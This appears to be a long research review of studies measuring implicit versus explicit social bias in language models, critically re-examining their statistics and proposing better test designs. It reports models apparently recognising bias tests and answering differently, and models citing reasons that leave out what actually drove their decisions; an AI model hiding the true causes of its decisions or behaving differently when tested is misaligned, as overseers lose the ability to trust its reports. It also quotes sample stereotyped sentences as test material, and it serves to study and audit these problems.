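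Reasoning does not always reduce measured bias. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) built 24 medical versions of the tests, with word pairs such as "compliant" and "non-compliant", and ran them on ten models in mid-2025. Every model had a positive average score. The averages were highest for race (0.61) and socioeconomic status (0.56), and reasoning did not significantly reduce them.

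### Wrinkles in place of "grandfather"

Sorting words is an artificial task. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses ordinary questions, and was meant to change only how the model learns who the people are. It builds on BBQ, a benchmark of short scenes, each with a question. In one scene, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. The scene doesn't include the answer, so the correct response is "unknown". In the indirect version, the two are called Person A and Person B, and a line of background mentions that A has smooth skin and B has wrinkles.

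The researchers took 140 candidate traits from a database of everyday associations and asked 110 people which group, if any, each one suggested. They kept the 60 traits on which enough people agreed, such as "prays namaz" for Muslims. No trait for race drew enough agreement, so the benchmark leaves race out and covers age, gender, region, religion, caste and socioeconomic status.

They tested 11 models. In the eight with downloadable weights, the mean bias score on ambiguous questions rose from 0.05 when the scene stated the group to 0.31 when traits implied it. The score combines how often a model names a person with how often that person is the stereotyped choice:

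bias = share of questions where it names someone × (2 × stereotyped share of those answers − 1)

We can therefore work out roughly which of the two changed.

| How the model learns the group | Names someone | Mean bias score | Stereotyped share of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 13% | 0.05 | About 70% |
| Implied by traits | 73% | 0.31 | About 71% |

Nearly all of the sixfold rise comes from models guessing more often. When they did name someone, they chose the stereotyped person at about the same rate in both versions. (The last column is approximate because it is calculated from averages.) This fits the view that safety training taught models to guess less often when a group is named, without changing whom they tend to choose when they do guess.

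Vedula and colleagues also ran two controls, one that replaced the traits with neutral facts, such as "Person A has a blue pen", and one that removed the traits. In these controls, the open models correctly declined to guess at least 93% of the time, so the labels "Person A" and "Person B" don't cause the guessing by themselves.

The prompts also differ in their instructions, because the indirect one told the model to answer from "the provided background characteristics and context", while the direct one mentioned only the context. A model might therefore use the wrinkles because it is following instructions. The neutral facts can't rule this out, because a detail like a blue pen gives the model nothing to base an answer on. Five worked examples in the prompt cut the mean score from 0.31 to 0.06, and a warning against stereotypes and a request for step-by-step reasoning each cut it to 0.13.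 The printed prompts for all three remedies leave out the phrase about background characteristics, and that omission may account for part of the improvement.

Some of the traits are hardly implicit. "Is homeless" and "lives in slum" directly describe poverty, and the only trait for Dalits, the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, is "is outcast". Caste and socioeconomic status had the highest mean scores, 0.60 and 0.43. Religion, with traits such as visiting a temple, had a mean of 0.11. Vedula and colleagues call gender the least affected category, but their reported averages imply a mean of about 0.24 for gender, higher than for religion or region.

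The three closed models, tested on a smaller set of 600 questions, did better. GPT-5-mini named someone in 58% of the ambiguous questions with traits, up from 11%, but its bias score fell slightly, from 0.12 to 0.09. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score also fell, from 0.06 to 0.03, while Claude 4.5 Haiku's rose from 0.02 to 0.10. Implied identity made all three models guess more, but mostly not in a stereotyped direction.

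An earlier benchmark, also called ImplicitBBQ, produced much milder results. Wagh and Srivastava (2025), in *The Dentist is an involved parent, the bartender is not*, had GPT-4.1 rewrite BBQ scenes using names, clothes and relationships, and tested only GPT-4o. Changes in GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from −7.2 percentage points for sexual orientation to +2.4 for religion. Some of the losses probably have little to do with stereotypes. In the gender scenes, accuracy fell by 4.2 points even though "a man and a woman" became names like "Taylor and Morgan", which give little clue to gender.

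### Dialect and stated identity

Dialect can also reveal a group without naming it. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a study of emergency triage, cites research that found covert rather than overt bias in language models, including bias against speakers of African American English. On Törnberg's hiring questions, the models favoured Black names but penalised the dialect, so an audit using only names would have missed the penalty.

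It isn't clear that the dialect penalty is about race. Models may penalise nonstandard grammar because it resembles informal writing, whoever the writer is. If so, the harm would still fall mainly on Black speakers, but removing racial associations from the model wouldn't fix it. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) extends this kind of test to Dutch and compares people's attitudes with those of models. Its human participants sorted Straattaal words and their Standard Dutch equivalents in an Implicit Association Test. Straattaal is a useful case because young people from several ethnic groups speak it, so an attitude towards it is not simply an attitude towards one group.

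### Seven tasks, seven models

*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of direct and indirect tests. It tested seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1, with about 45,000 prompts on nine kinds of bias. Its main finding is that models counter stereotypes on explicit tasks but reproduce them on implicit ones. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, a security vendor with a commercial interest in showing that standard safety tests miss problems.

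Their stereotype score is the number of stereotyped answers divided by the number of prompts the model answered. The averages below are calculated from their results for each model.

| Task | Their label | Average score | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose who gets a role or resource | Explicit | 0.99 | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Choose the more plausible of two sentences | Explicit | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.82 |
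| Write a short comparison | Semi-explicit | 0.61 | 0.32 to 0.98 |
| Complete a sentence | Implicit | 0.90 | 0.57 to 0.99 |
| Fill in a blank with a group | Implicit | 0.99 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Choose what happens next | Implicit | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.38 |
| Assign two people to two roles | Implicit | 0.63 | 0.07 to 0.98 |

These numbers don't support the headline claim. The most explicit task has one of the highest scores, and an implicit task has the lowest average. In four of the seven models, the explicit tasks have a higher average than the implicit ones. Across all seven models, the average is 0.76 for explicit tasks and 0.69 for implicit ones.

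In the example that Kumar and colleagues call the sharpest, the difference is also in the wrong direction. GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.00 when it had to choose who gets a role or resource, and 0.57 when it completed sentences. They attribute this to safety training, because the model refused 22.9% of the decision prompts and only 1.6% of the sentence completions. But the score excludes refusals, even though a refusal is arguably the best possible answer to a question like "should the Brahmin or the Chamar eat with the village elders?"

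If refusals count as unstereotyped, the two figures become about 77% and 56%, and the explicit task still looks worse. But the decision figure of 1.00 comes from only 1,227 answers on a task with 2,478 prompts. If the model received all the prompts and every missing answer counts as unstereotyped, that figure drops to 50% and the order reverses. GPT-OSS-120B's score of 1.00 on the same task comes from only 136 answers.

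The tasks' scores aren't on a common scale either. Kumar and colleagues treat 0.5 as neutral, but the question about what happens next has three options, so a model that answered at random would score 0.33. In the plausibility task, the first sentence is always the one about the marginalised group, so a model that tends to pick the first sentence, whatever it says, would appear to stereotype.

A comparison within one task is more convincing. When filling in blanks about race, the models refused 13.6% of prompts with a negative description and 3.4% of those with a positive one. For caste, they refused 8.7% and 1.0%. The models were thus more willing to call a Brahmin "pure" than to call a Chamar "polluted", although both answers draw on the same hierarchy. The negative and positive prompts have the same format, so this is decent evidence that safety training targets insults more than flattering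 stereotypes.

### Counting the steps before the answer

All these tests score a model's final answer. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, instead counted reasoning tokens, the tokens a model produces before answering. Their prompt lists the words for each category and sets a rule, such as "always categorize men as related to family and women as related to career". The model must then apply the rule to a name, such as Steve, so the right answer is always clear. The researchers compare the number of reasoning tokens under a rule that fits the stereotype with the number under the opposite rule.

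OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the rule went against the familiar association. The difference was significant in nine of the ten tests, which covered race, gender, age and some non-social topics. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B mostly showed the same pattern, though DeepSeek's differences were smaller. In *When AI Hesitates*, an interview about the study, Lai (2026) concludes that reasoning models took longer over information that defied stereotypes, "just like humans". *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published the study.

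Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception on the race and gender tests, where it used more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. It often reasoned about whether the task was biased, so the extra tokens may reflect caution about a sensitive request. Caution could also partly explain other models' token use, and a raw token count doesn't distinguish caution from difficulty.

The measure also picks up associations that aren't prejudices. All five models used more tokens when they had to link flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. A higher count therefore shows only that a pairing doesn't match a familiar pattern. The same is true of the human test, so this isn't a fault in the adaptation. Lee and Lai suggest that the extra effort could degrade a model's reasoning about people who defy stereotypes, but they leave this to future work.

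Bias scores based on a model's answers can disagree with scores based on its effort, measured in tokens. In Apsel and Jones's study, OpenAI's o3 had the lowest word association score, while the smaller o3-mini had some of the clearest differences in token counts. This comparison is only suggestive because they are different models, but even-handed answers don't rule out a stereotyped pattern in how a model reaches them.

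### Is an association just knowledge?

A model that has to divide "wedding" and "office" between Julia and Ben can't answer "neither", and it has little to base its answer on except which words tend to appear with which names. A sociologist who answered on the same basis would also get a high bias score, but we wouldn't conclude that the sociologist is sexist.

Some prompts come close to asking how people perceive or describe different groups. Kumar and colleagues tell models to assign roles "based on common societal perceptions". Jia and colleagues ask which of two patients, one Black and one White, is "more likely to be described as adherent". In the Chicago hospital notes that Sun and colleagues studied, Black patients had much higher odds of a negative descriptor than White patients, so a model that names the White patient may be accurately describing how clinicians write.

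Detecting bias in text requires knowledge of stereotypes, and Bai and colleagues warn that a model with no associations might be unable to detect them. A low association score is therefore not clearly a good sign in a model used to detect bias.

A model's score on a word-association test can't be a pure measure of its knowledge of stereotypes. In Apsel and Jones's results, Claude's score fell from 0.59 to 0.18 when it reasoned, though it presumably still knew the same racial stereotypes. The score must therefore also depend on how readily the model expresses what it knows. The more usual argument is that associations predict decisions, as both Bai and colleagues and Jia and colleagues found. That evidence is weaker because their decision tasks reuse the content of the word lists, so a model could draw on the same knowledge in both.

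Tests that ask for a judgment about particular people are harder to dismiss as evidence of a model's own bias. Vedula's study asked models who had struggled with the phone, not what society thinks of old people, and it allowed "unknown" as an answer. Choosing the older person could be defended as a sensible guess, since older people probably do have more trouble with apps, but that defence is weak for a question like "who is the criminal?". The dialect experiments are stronger evidence still, because the models rated one message as angrier than another with the same content in a different dialect.

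The objection seems largely right for word lists but much weaker for judgments about people. If any unstated stereotyped association counts as implicit bias, the word lists do measure it, but on their own they aren't good evidence that a model will treat anyone unfairly.

### Explicitness or format

Direct and indirect tests often differ in the kind of answer they allow. BBQ lets a model answer that it lacks information, while the word association test forces a choice for every word. This difference alone could explain why GPT-4's results were near-perfect on BBQ but stereotyped on the word association test.

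Bai and colleagues also had GPT-4 write a single profile and answer yes or no, rather than divide two subjects between two people. It approved of a woman studying science 91% of the time and of a woman studying humanities 100% of the time, a much smaller bias than in the paired version. The stereotype was the same and the prompts were about equally subtle, so the change in format must explain most of the reduction.

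A forced choice magnifies small preferences that a yes-or-no test can hide. Suppose a model rates Ben's suitability for the management workshop at 8.1 out of 10 and Julia's at 8.0. If it answers yes to anyone above 5, it approves both every time, and a yes-or-no test finds no bias. If it has to choose the better candidate, it chooses Ben every time, and the bias looks total.

Defenders of the paired format can argue that employers do choose between candidates, so the preference it magnifies has real effects. That is a good reason to use paired tests, but it doesn't show that the bias is hidden or implicit. A direct question could also ask for a choice between two groups, such as "Who is better suited to management, men or women?"

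### Models that recognise the test

A model that recognises an indirect bias test may give the answers its safety training rewarded, and the test would then work like a direct one. Newer models could easily have learned what these prompts look like, because the Implicit Association Test (IAT) is famous and Bai's version has been public since 2024. Bias came up in 88% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning on Lee and Lai's tests, and the abbreviation "IAT" appeared 1,672 times.

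In Kumar's role assignment task, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.07, meaning it gave the lower-status role to the member of the privileged group 93% of the time, even though the prompt asked for common perceptions. A model with no preference would score about 0.5, so 0.07 looks more like overcorrection than fairness.

Recognising the IAT doesn't fully explain the differences in token use. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the test only seven times and the two open models never did, yet all three used more tokens for most counter-stereotyped rules. Lee and Lai also found that Claude named the test more often under the counter-stereotyped rule (1,231 times against 441), but wrote more under the stereotyped rule on the race and gender tests. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the number of mentions is only a lower bound on recognition.

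Safety training discourages stereotypes, so a model that recognizes a bias test should usually get a lower bias score. Recognition could therefore explain a low score but is unlikely to explain a high one. When Claude's association score drops to 0.18 with reasoning, the model may be applying egalitarian values that it would also apply to a real job applicant, or it may have recognized that the question was testing for bias.

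## Whether models recognise bias in their own output

A model can label a sentence as stereotyped and then write something similar itself. If models could also detect bias in their own output, developers could have them audit themselves, which would be much cheaper than hiring people. Most studies find a gap between what models recognise as biased and what they produce, but they don't all measure the same gap, and some never show the model its own output.

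### Stories first, judgments later

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study. In it, 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as a low income, and a situation, such as going to a concert. The model filled in the rest. Six of the seven authors work for Giskard, which sells AI testing and benefits if standard bias benchmarks look inadequate, but the team has published its data and code.

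Three smaller models then read every story and filled in a form covering 19 of the character's attributes, such as religion, education and occupation. The form recorded a value only if at least two models agreed on it. The researchers checked 30 stories by hand and found that the form contradicted their own reading 4.8% of the time on average, and 13% of the time for occupation.

To find associations, the researchers calculated how much more common a trait b was when the prompt had fixed a fact a:

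lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

If 10% of all characters work in the arts but 30% of non-binary characters do, the lift is 3. The researchers kept statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2, which left 1,580 associations across all models and languages.

About eight people from a UK panel of 247 rated each association from 1 to 5 for whether it reinforces a harmful stereotype. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4. Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations and roughly 200 others. Every model linked non-binary characters with creative work, and low income with little schooling. Most raters thought both links were common in real life, so an association rated harmful isn't necessarily false.

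The same 23 models then rated the associations. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the human averages. Even a perfect predictor of average opinion on this panel would reach only about 0.8, because people disagreed a lot and only eight rated each association. The models rated stereotypes about income, education, age and religion as less harmful than people did, and gender stereotypes as more harmful, but the differences were at most about 0.3 points on the five-point scale.

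In a company article, *Every frontier LLM generates harmful stereotypes in open-ended generation*, Le Jeune and Rivera Campos (2026) go further, saying that every model generates associations that the model itself classifies as harmful. The correlation can't establish this, because it averages over all the models and includes many associations that a given model never produced. The claim is still probably true, since each model produced at least 20 harmful associations and the models' judgements of harm mostly matched people's. But the article is less careful than the paper, listing the link between high income and Jewish characters as shared by all 23 models when the paper found it in 10.

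The models' later ratings do not show that they knowingly wrote harmful stories. They wrote the stories before anyone asked them about harm, and the prompt told them to reveal many details of the character's background. More importantly, the bias exists only across many stories. There is nothing wrong with one story about a non-binary painter, and a model writing it has no access to the hundreds of others in which it also made non-binary characters artists. By the time the model rates the association, the researchers have already counted the cases and stated the pattern in a single sentence.

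Warning the models before they wrote helped only a little. On a smaller set of prompts, they produced 94 harmful associations with no instruction about fairness and 81 when told not to rely on stereotypes. After correction for multiple comparisons, that drop was not statistically significant, but the drop in all associations, from 393 to 327, was significant. Asking for "fairness and objectivity" left the harmful count at 94.

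### Self-reflection without the model's own answers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, describe their method as self-reflection. A model first takes an association test, in which it fills two gaps in a sentence such as "___ relates to good as ___ relates to bad". It chooses from a shuffled list of ten words, five for each of two groups, and its answer counts as stereotyped only if both words fit the stereotype.

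The researchers then fill the gaps with the groups themselves, in the stereotyped order, and ask the model to rate its agreement with the sentence. "Agree" and "strongly agree" count as stereotyped, while "neutral" does not. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 2 70B, with 200 runs per test. The averages below are calculated from their results for each model.

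| Stereotype | Stereotyped choice of words | Agreement with the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and occupation | 92% | 32% |
| Gender and career or family | 77% | 15% |
| Disability | 73% | 9% |
| Age | 67% | 1% |
| Gender and science or arts | 62% | 5% |
| Race | 36% | 1% |

The gap is large, but the two columns have different baselines. A model that picked two words at random would give a stereotyped answer 28% of the time (5/10 × 5/9), and a model that always picked one word from each group, in random order, would do so 50% of the time. The race result is therefore weak evidence of a stereotype. On the agreement question, a random answer would count as stereotyped 40% of the time, and a model can always avoid a stereotyped answer by choosing "neutral".

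The name "self-reflection" is also misleading. The model judges a sentence the researchers wrote, and it gets the same kind of sentence whether or not its first answers were stereotyped. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared indirect and direct questions, much as Bai and colleagues did, but did not test whether a model notices the stereotype in its own answers.

### "Could you be wrong?"

Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, gave ChatGPT-4o a word association test from Bai and colleagues, with the names Sara and John. The model gave all seven home and family words to Sara and all seven work words to John. Hills then asked, "Could you be wrong?" in the same conversation, so the model still had its answers in view. It replied that its answer had "followed traditional gender-role stereotypes" and offered to revise the list.

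Hills got consistent results across more than ten runs of the exchange, and similar results from Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The question doesn't mention gender or bias, so the model must have identified the problem from the list itself or from knowing what such lists usually test. This is decent evidence that the model can recognise the stereotype after writing it.

Hills's three demonstrations all start from a flawed answer, so they aren't evidence that the model can tell its biased answers from its unbiased ones. One uses a stereotyped word list, another a medical question about an organ that doesn't exist, and the third a summary that left out contrary evidence. A model that always replied "yes" and named the most likely objection would do well on all three. Hills measured hits but not false alarms. If a model reports a stereotype after 95 of 100 biased lists, and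 also after 90 of 100 lists that mix home and work words evenly between the names, its hit rate is 95%, but its d′, which measures how well it distinguishes the two kinds of list, is only about 0.4.

The reply also said that the first prompt hadn't specified how to match the words, so the list may partly reflect knowledge of stereotypes, as in other word association tests.

### Reasons that leave something out

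An auditor could also search a model's written reasoning for mentions of race or religion instead of asking the second question. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated method to find factors that change a model's decisions but are missing from its stated reasons.

The method groups similar job or loan applications and gives a language model 30 of them, three from each of ten groups. This model suggests features that might influence a decision, such as the applicant's gender or tone of writing, without seeing any decisions by the model under test. It also writes instructions for adding each feature to an application and for removing it.

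Another model discards candidates whose edits would change something else as well. This step removed 42% of them. The method also drops any feature that appears as a reason in more than 30% of the tested model's ordinary responses.

The remaining features go through a paired test. The model under test judges two versions of each application, one with the feature strengthened and one with it weakened or removed. Only pairs with different decisions count. If n₊ is the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the version with the feature, and n₋ is the number in which it accepts only the other version, then

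z = (n₊ − n₋) / √(n₊ + n₋)

A feature with no influence should produce about as many flips in one direction as in the other. The method tests features on growing batches of applications, drops features that have little chance of reaching significance, and applies a stricter standard when it tests more features. It then checks the model's reasoning in the flipped pairs and reports a feature only if the model cited it in at most 30% of them.

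Arcuschin and colleagues used the method on seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. Most of the effects they found changed acceptance rates by 2 to 6 percentage points. The gender effects favoured women, and the race effects favoured minority applicants. They also found factors that nobody had proposed in advance. QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, though the job didn't require it, and two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone.

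To validate the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour or penalise certain features, and either to hide this bias or to state it in its reasoning. The method found 85% of the hidden biases and filtered out all the stated ones.

In the paper's main example, two loan applications differ only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejects one, citing the applicant's debts, and approves the other on the grounds that good credit outweighs the same debts. It doesn't cite religion in either case. Over 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs where its decision changed.

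Most of the flips behind that 12.4% probably had little to do with religion. The reported p-value corresponds to a z of about 4.9, and 3.7% of 2,500 is a difference of about 92 decisions, so there must have been about 350 flips, roughly 220 in one direction and 130 in the other. If chance flips are equally common in both directions, and religion only ever helped minority applicants, about 260 of the 350 were chance and 90 were due to religion. A model that cited religion whenever it changed the decision, and only then, would cite it in about 26% of the flipped pairs. That is below the 30% limit, so the method would still report the bias as unmentioned. Claude's 12.4% is lower than this estimate, so it probably left something out, but much less than the raw figure suggests.

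The method can also be too lenient. A statement that race is irrelevant counts as citing race, so a model could say this, let race affect its decisions, and pass, even though a false denial is worse for an auditor than no mention of race. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up demographic details far more often than the other models and sometimes called them irrelevant. The method found few unmentioned biases in Grok, but that doesn't mean its decisions were fairer.

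### Three explanations for the gap

Recognising a stereotype and avoiding it may be different tasks. A model rating a sentence answers one question about it, while a model writing a story makes hundreds of choices and isn't prompted to consider stereotypes at each one. This explanation fits the *StereoTales* results well, because the pattern that the models rated could not be seen in any single story.

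Some tests also make the stereotyped answer look like the right one. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes*, a 2025 study of staged debates, used prompts that included a "stereotyped-region expert". Models gave this role to Arabs in over 89% of debates about terrorism, compared with 20% for a random choice. The paper argues that the models therefore did more than acknowledge a stereotype, but a model that only knew which group the stereotype concerns would also choose Arabs far more than 20% of the time. The paper itself suggests repeating the test with neutral labels such as "Expert A".

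Another possibility is that the model infers from the follow-up question which answer is wanted. The wording of a question can change how readily a detector reports bias, and "Could you be wrong?" encourages the model to admit a fault. Safety training may also have taught models to reject openly stated stereotypes without changing their other choices. When Zhao and colleagues trained two small Llama models on people's preferences for harmless answers, agreement with stereotypes fell towards zero, while stereotyped word choices stayed about the same. This is the best evidence for the safety-training explanation, but it may not apply to larger models. The untuned version of Llama 3.1 405B had an agreement score of only 0.03, while the tuned version averaged 0.21 in the main test.

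Asking a model to check for stereotypes can also change how it represents people internally. In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how pleasant or unpleasant four small models' internal representations of the word "person" were after descriptions of different groups. The request reduced the variance across descriptions by 73% to 88%, depending on the model. They also report that bias grew for some groups, but they calculated bias for individual groups by dividing each gap in pleasantness by the overall spread, which the request had reduced. If the variance falls by 80%, a gap that shrinks by 40% will appear to have grown by a third.

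The remaining explanation is that the reasons a model gives may not be what caused its decision. It may instead produce a plausible case for the answer, as Claude seemed to do with the applicant's debts. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, found that bias in the written reasoning of five open models was only moderately correlated with bias in their answers (below 0.6 in most cases). Another language model judged which reasoning was biased, and its mistakes would lower the correlation. But when given unbiased reasoning in the prompt, all five models gave less biased answers. Written reasoning therefore does influence the decision, even though it's an incomplete record of the causes.

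Each of these explanations probably accounts for part of the gap. The difference between tasks best explains the story results, the wording of the question best explains the admissions of bias, and incomplete reasons best explain the loan decision results.

### How to tell them apart

Researchers could edit the conversation to test whether a follow-up question suggests the expected answer. They would show the model a stereotyped list in half of the runs and an evenly mixed list in the other half, present each as the model's own earlier answer, and then ask the same question. If the model reports bias equally often in both cases, the question is producing those reports. Researchers should also present the same lists as another model's work, because *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate their own outputs more favourably than identical ones attributed to a different model.

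It is useful to compare how a model judges its own stories one at a time and in a batch. If it finds no bias in any single story but detects a stereotyped pattern across 200 of them, it missed the pattern earlier because it saw too few stories at once. If it also misses the pattern in the batch, yet labels that pattern as biased when someone states it, it can judge a stereotype described to it but can't detect one in its stories.

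To test whether a model recognises bias in its decisions, researchers could ask it to predict whether changing an applicant's religion would change its verdict, then make the change several times and check. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes a similar test using suggestions from users. Eleven frontier models reported whether a suggestion had influenced their answer, with balanced accuracy ranging from 0.50 (chance) to 0.66. Most failed to disclose suggestions that had influenced them, and the two that frequently disclosed influence also reported it for suggestions that had made no difference.

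Training can greatly improve a model's ability to recognise bias in its own output. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86 after training based on what had actually changed its answers. This suggests that a model's stated reasons can be connected to the causes of its answers. No one has tested whether the skill extends to race or gender, which models have learned to discuss with care.

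### Using a model to audit itself

Asking a model to check its own output is most useful for problems that are visible in a single text. Asking "Could you be wrong?" takes little effort, and a specific answer such as "I gave all the career words to John" is easy to check. A general admission of bias is weak evidence until someone has measured how often the model reports bias that isn't there.

A model's report that its own output is unbiased should carry very little weight. In *StereoTales*, education, employment and income were among the attributes with the most harmful associations, and models also underrated the harm for these attributes. Switching to another company's model may not help much, because the models shared this weakness. The language of the audit also matters, because about half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in at most two of the study's ten languages.

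To test a model's decisions about people for bias, it's better to change the application and see whether the decision changes than to ask the model for its reasons. Models can still suggest features to test and rewrite the applications, as they did for Arcuschin and colleagues. The evidence of bias then comes from the decisions, so it doesn't depend on the model explaining them accurately.

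## Test designs that separate implicit from explicit bias

Detectors usually score lower on implicit bias than on explicit bias. Implicit and explicit test texts usually differ in more than how openly they express bias, and any of these other differences could lower the score, as could the difficulty of recognising hints.

Implicit and explicit test sentences can also differ in length. *ImpScore* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained an automatic measure of how implicit a sentence is on 56,290 pairs of implicit and explicit sentences. The implicit sentences averaged 110 characters and the explicit ones 67. A detector that handles longer texts badly would do worse on the implicit half of such a dataset even if it understood every implied meaning.

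Implicit texts also tend to require more background knowledge. *ParsHate* (2026), a Persian benchmark, reports that a fine-tuned Llama 3 had an F1 of 84 out of 100 on explicit hate and between 2 and 5 on three kinds of implicit hate. One of the implicit posts makes sense only to readers who know that Mahmoud Ahmadinejad embraced Hugo Chávez's mother at Chávez's funeral, which caused a religious controversy in Iran. A model may miss the hostility in this post only because it lacks information about the funeral.

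A detector can score differently on two equally difficult test sets if they contain different shares of hateful texts. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Patwa and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on explicit hate and tested them on implicit hate from four datasets. BERT, an older language model, had an F1 of 0.82 on one dataset and 0.25 on another. Its hit rate was 100% on both, but its precision was 69% on the first and 14% on the second. Three similar models got almost the same figures. All four probably flagged nearly every text, in which case the difference in F1 comes from the share of hateful texts in each set.

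Researchers also disagree about which texts are implicit. Wang, Zhu and colleagues classify 16% of the hateful texts in one well-known dataset as implicit (3,439 of 22,175). Zhao, Patwa and colleagues, who separate the texts by whether they contain obvious slurs, classify 83% of the hateful texts in that dataset as implicit.

*GPT-HateCheck* (2024) tested whether implicitness alone explained why HateBERT, an older detector, had failed on many machine-written test sentences. The researchers tried a version of HateBERT trained on the implicit hate in ToxiGen. It did much worse, labelling most of the sentences as not hateful. The extra training may mainly have raised the detector's threshold for labelling a sentence hateful.

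### Four versions of each claim

In a crossed design, researchers write an open version of each biased claim, which states the prejudice, and a veiled version, which leaves readers to infer it. They match each version with an unbiased text about the same group and topic, in the same style. For example, all four texts might begin "Margaret retires in three years."

| | Biased | Matched unbiased text |
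|---|---|---|
| Open | She's too old to learn the new software quickly. | She's too busy to learn the new software quickly. |
| Veiled | Let's give her the new software if there's no rush. | Let's give her the new software if there's a spare licence. |

The texts have similar lengths, and half the texts in each row are biased, so neither length nor base rate can explain a difference between the rows. A detector that reacts to any mention of retirement will flag all four texts, while one that relies on the words "too old" will catch only the open claim.

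The test needs the unbiased veiled text to measure how readily the detector flags indirect remarks in general. *HateCheck* (2020) is a partial precedent. Its harmless sentences include negated insults, replies that challenge hate speech, and abuse of objects instead of people, but it doesn't pair open and veiled versions of the same claim.

*Aligned but Blind* (2025) uses similar matching to test a model's own racial bias. Its direct and indirect prompts have the same length, word order and phrasing so that, as far as possible, they differ only in implicitness. But the tasks still differ, because the model has to produce an association for the indirect prompts and rate one for the direct prompts.

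Medicine already has some useful pairs of texts. *Beyond Words*, a guide to teaching medical students about language, recommends two sample charts by Goddu and colleagues. In one, the patient comes in "with 10/10 pain", and in the other, he comes in "stating he has 10/10 pain". An explicitly biased version could say that he is exaggerating.

Real edits could supply more examples. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) compares 66,297 sections of AI-drafted notes with the versions that clinicians finalised. Of the 14,207 drafts with a stigmatizing term, clinicians removed at least one such term from 23%. But the term they removed most often was "control", and a doctor could delete a phrase about blood sugar control for reasons unrelated to stigma. People would have to check that each edit changed the judgment in the text but not the facts.

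Matching implicit examples with explicit ones can't equalise the background knowledge they require, because only the coded references need decoding. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such knowledge separately. Researchers could ask the model in another conversation what each reference means, then compare its hit rates on the references it can and can't explain.

### Rewriting explicit tweets as implicit ones

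Writing hundreds of veiled claims by hand is slow, so Zhao, Patwa and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite 1,000 explicitly hateful tweets. They told it to keep the target group and the prejudice but replace slurs and direct attacks with devices such as coded language, sarcasm and stereotypes posed as questions. People then checked whether each rewrite kept the original's meaning and target, and only 375 passed.

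The researchers trained five detectors only on explicit hate, then tested them on these rewrites. Scores ranged from 0.55 for HateXplain to 0.76 for CADET, the researchers' own system, which they had trained to give a text the same label when its style changes.

The paper calls these scores macro F1, but its description of the test doesn't mention any harmless texts that counted toward them. If there were none, and the scores are ordinary F1 for hateful texts, the share of hateful texts detected was between 38% and 61%. The paper also says CADET showed "minimal degradation" after rewriting, but it discusses scores only for the rewrites, not for the 375 originals, so the size of any drop is unclear.

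Zhao, Patwa and colleagues had GPT-4 turn hateful tweets into harmless ones to confirm that the detectors weren't flagging every rewritten text, but they left the harmless tweets out of the scores. If they had published the false alarm rate on those tweets, readers could have calculated d′ for veiled texts.

Harmless rewrites are also the best protection against style revealing which texts are biased. In the prompt's sample rewrite, a one-line insult becomes two polished sentences beginning "I find it fascinating how". If a model writes all the veiled biased texts and people write all the harmless ones, a detector can score well by flagging polished irony, or badly by treating polished prose as harmless. Style is a less useful clue when the same model writes both kinds of text. Researchers can check for remaining clues by training a simple classifier on features such as length and punctuation.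 If the classifier can tell the biased texts from the unbiased ones, the test set needs more work.

Rewriting a text can change a model's verdict even when the facts stay the same. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) reports that models made different decisions about money for two stylistic versions of the same consumer complaint between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. These differences remained among rewrites that had passed an independent check of their facts. A test of veiled bias therefore needs a control in which a model rewrites open claims as other open claims. The share of verdicts that change in this control shows how much of the effect comes from rewriting alone.

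Selection is harder to control. The 375 surviving tweets may express prejudices that are unusually easy to hint at. Models can also refuse to rewrite the worst material, as they did with some extremely offensive sentences in *What's Taboo for You?* (2025). Comparing 1,000 open tweets with 375 veiled ones would then confound explicitness with severity. A fair comparison uses only the claims for which all four texts passed the checks.

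### The same drop in hits from two causes

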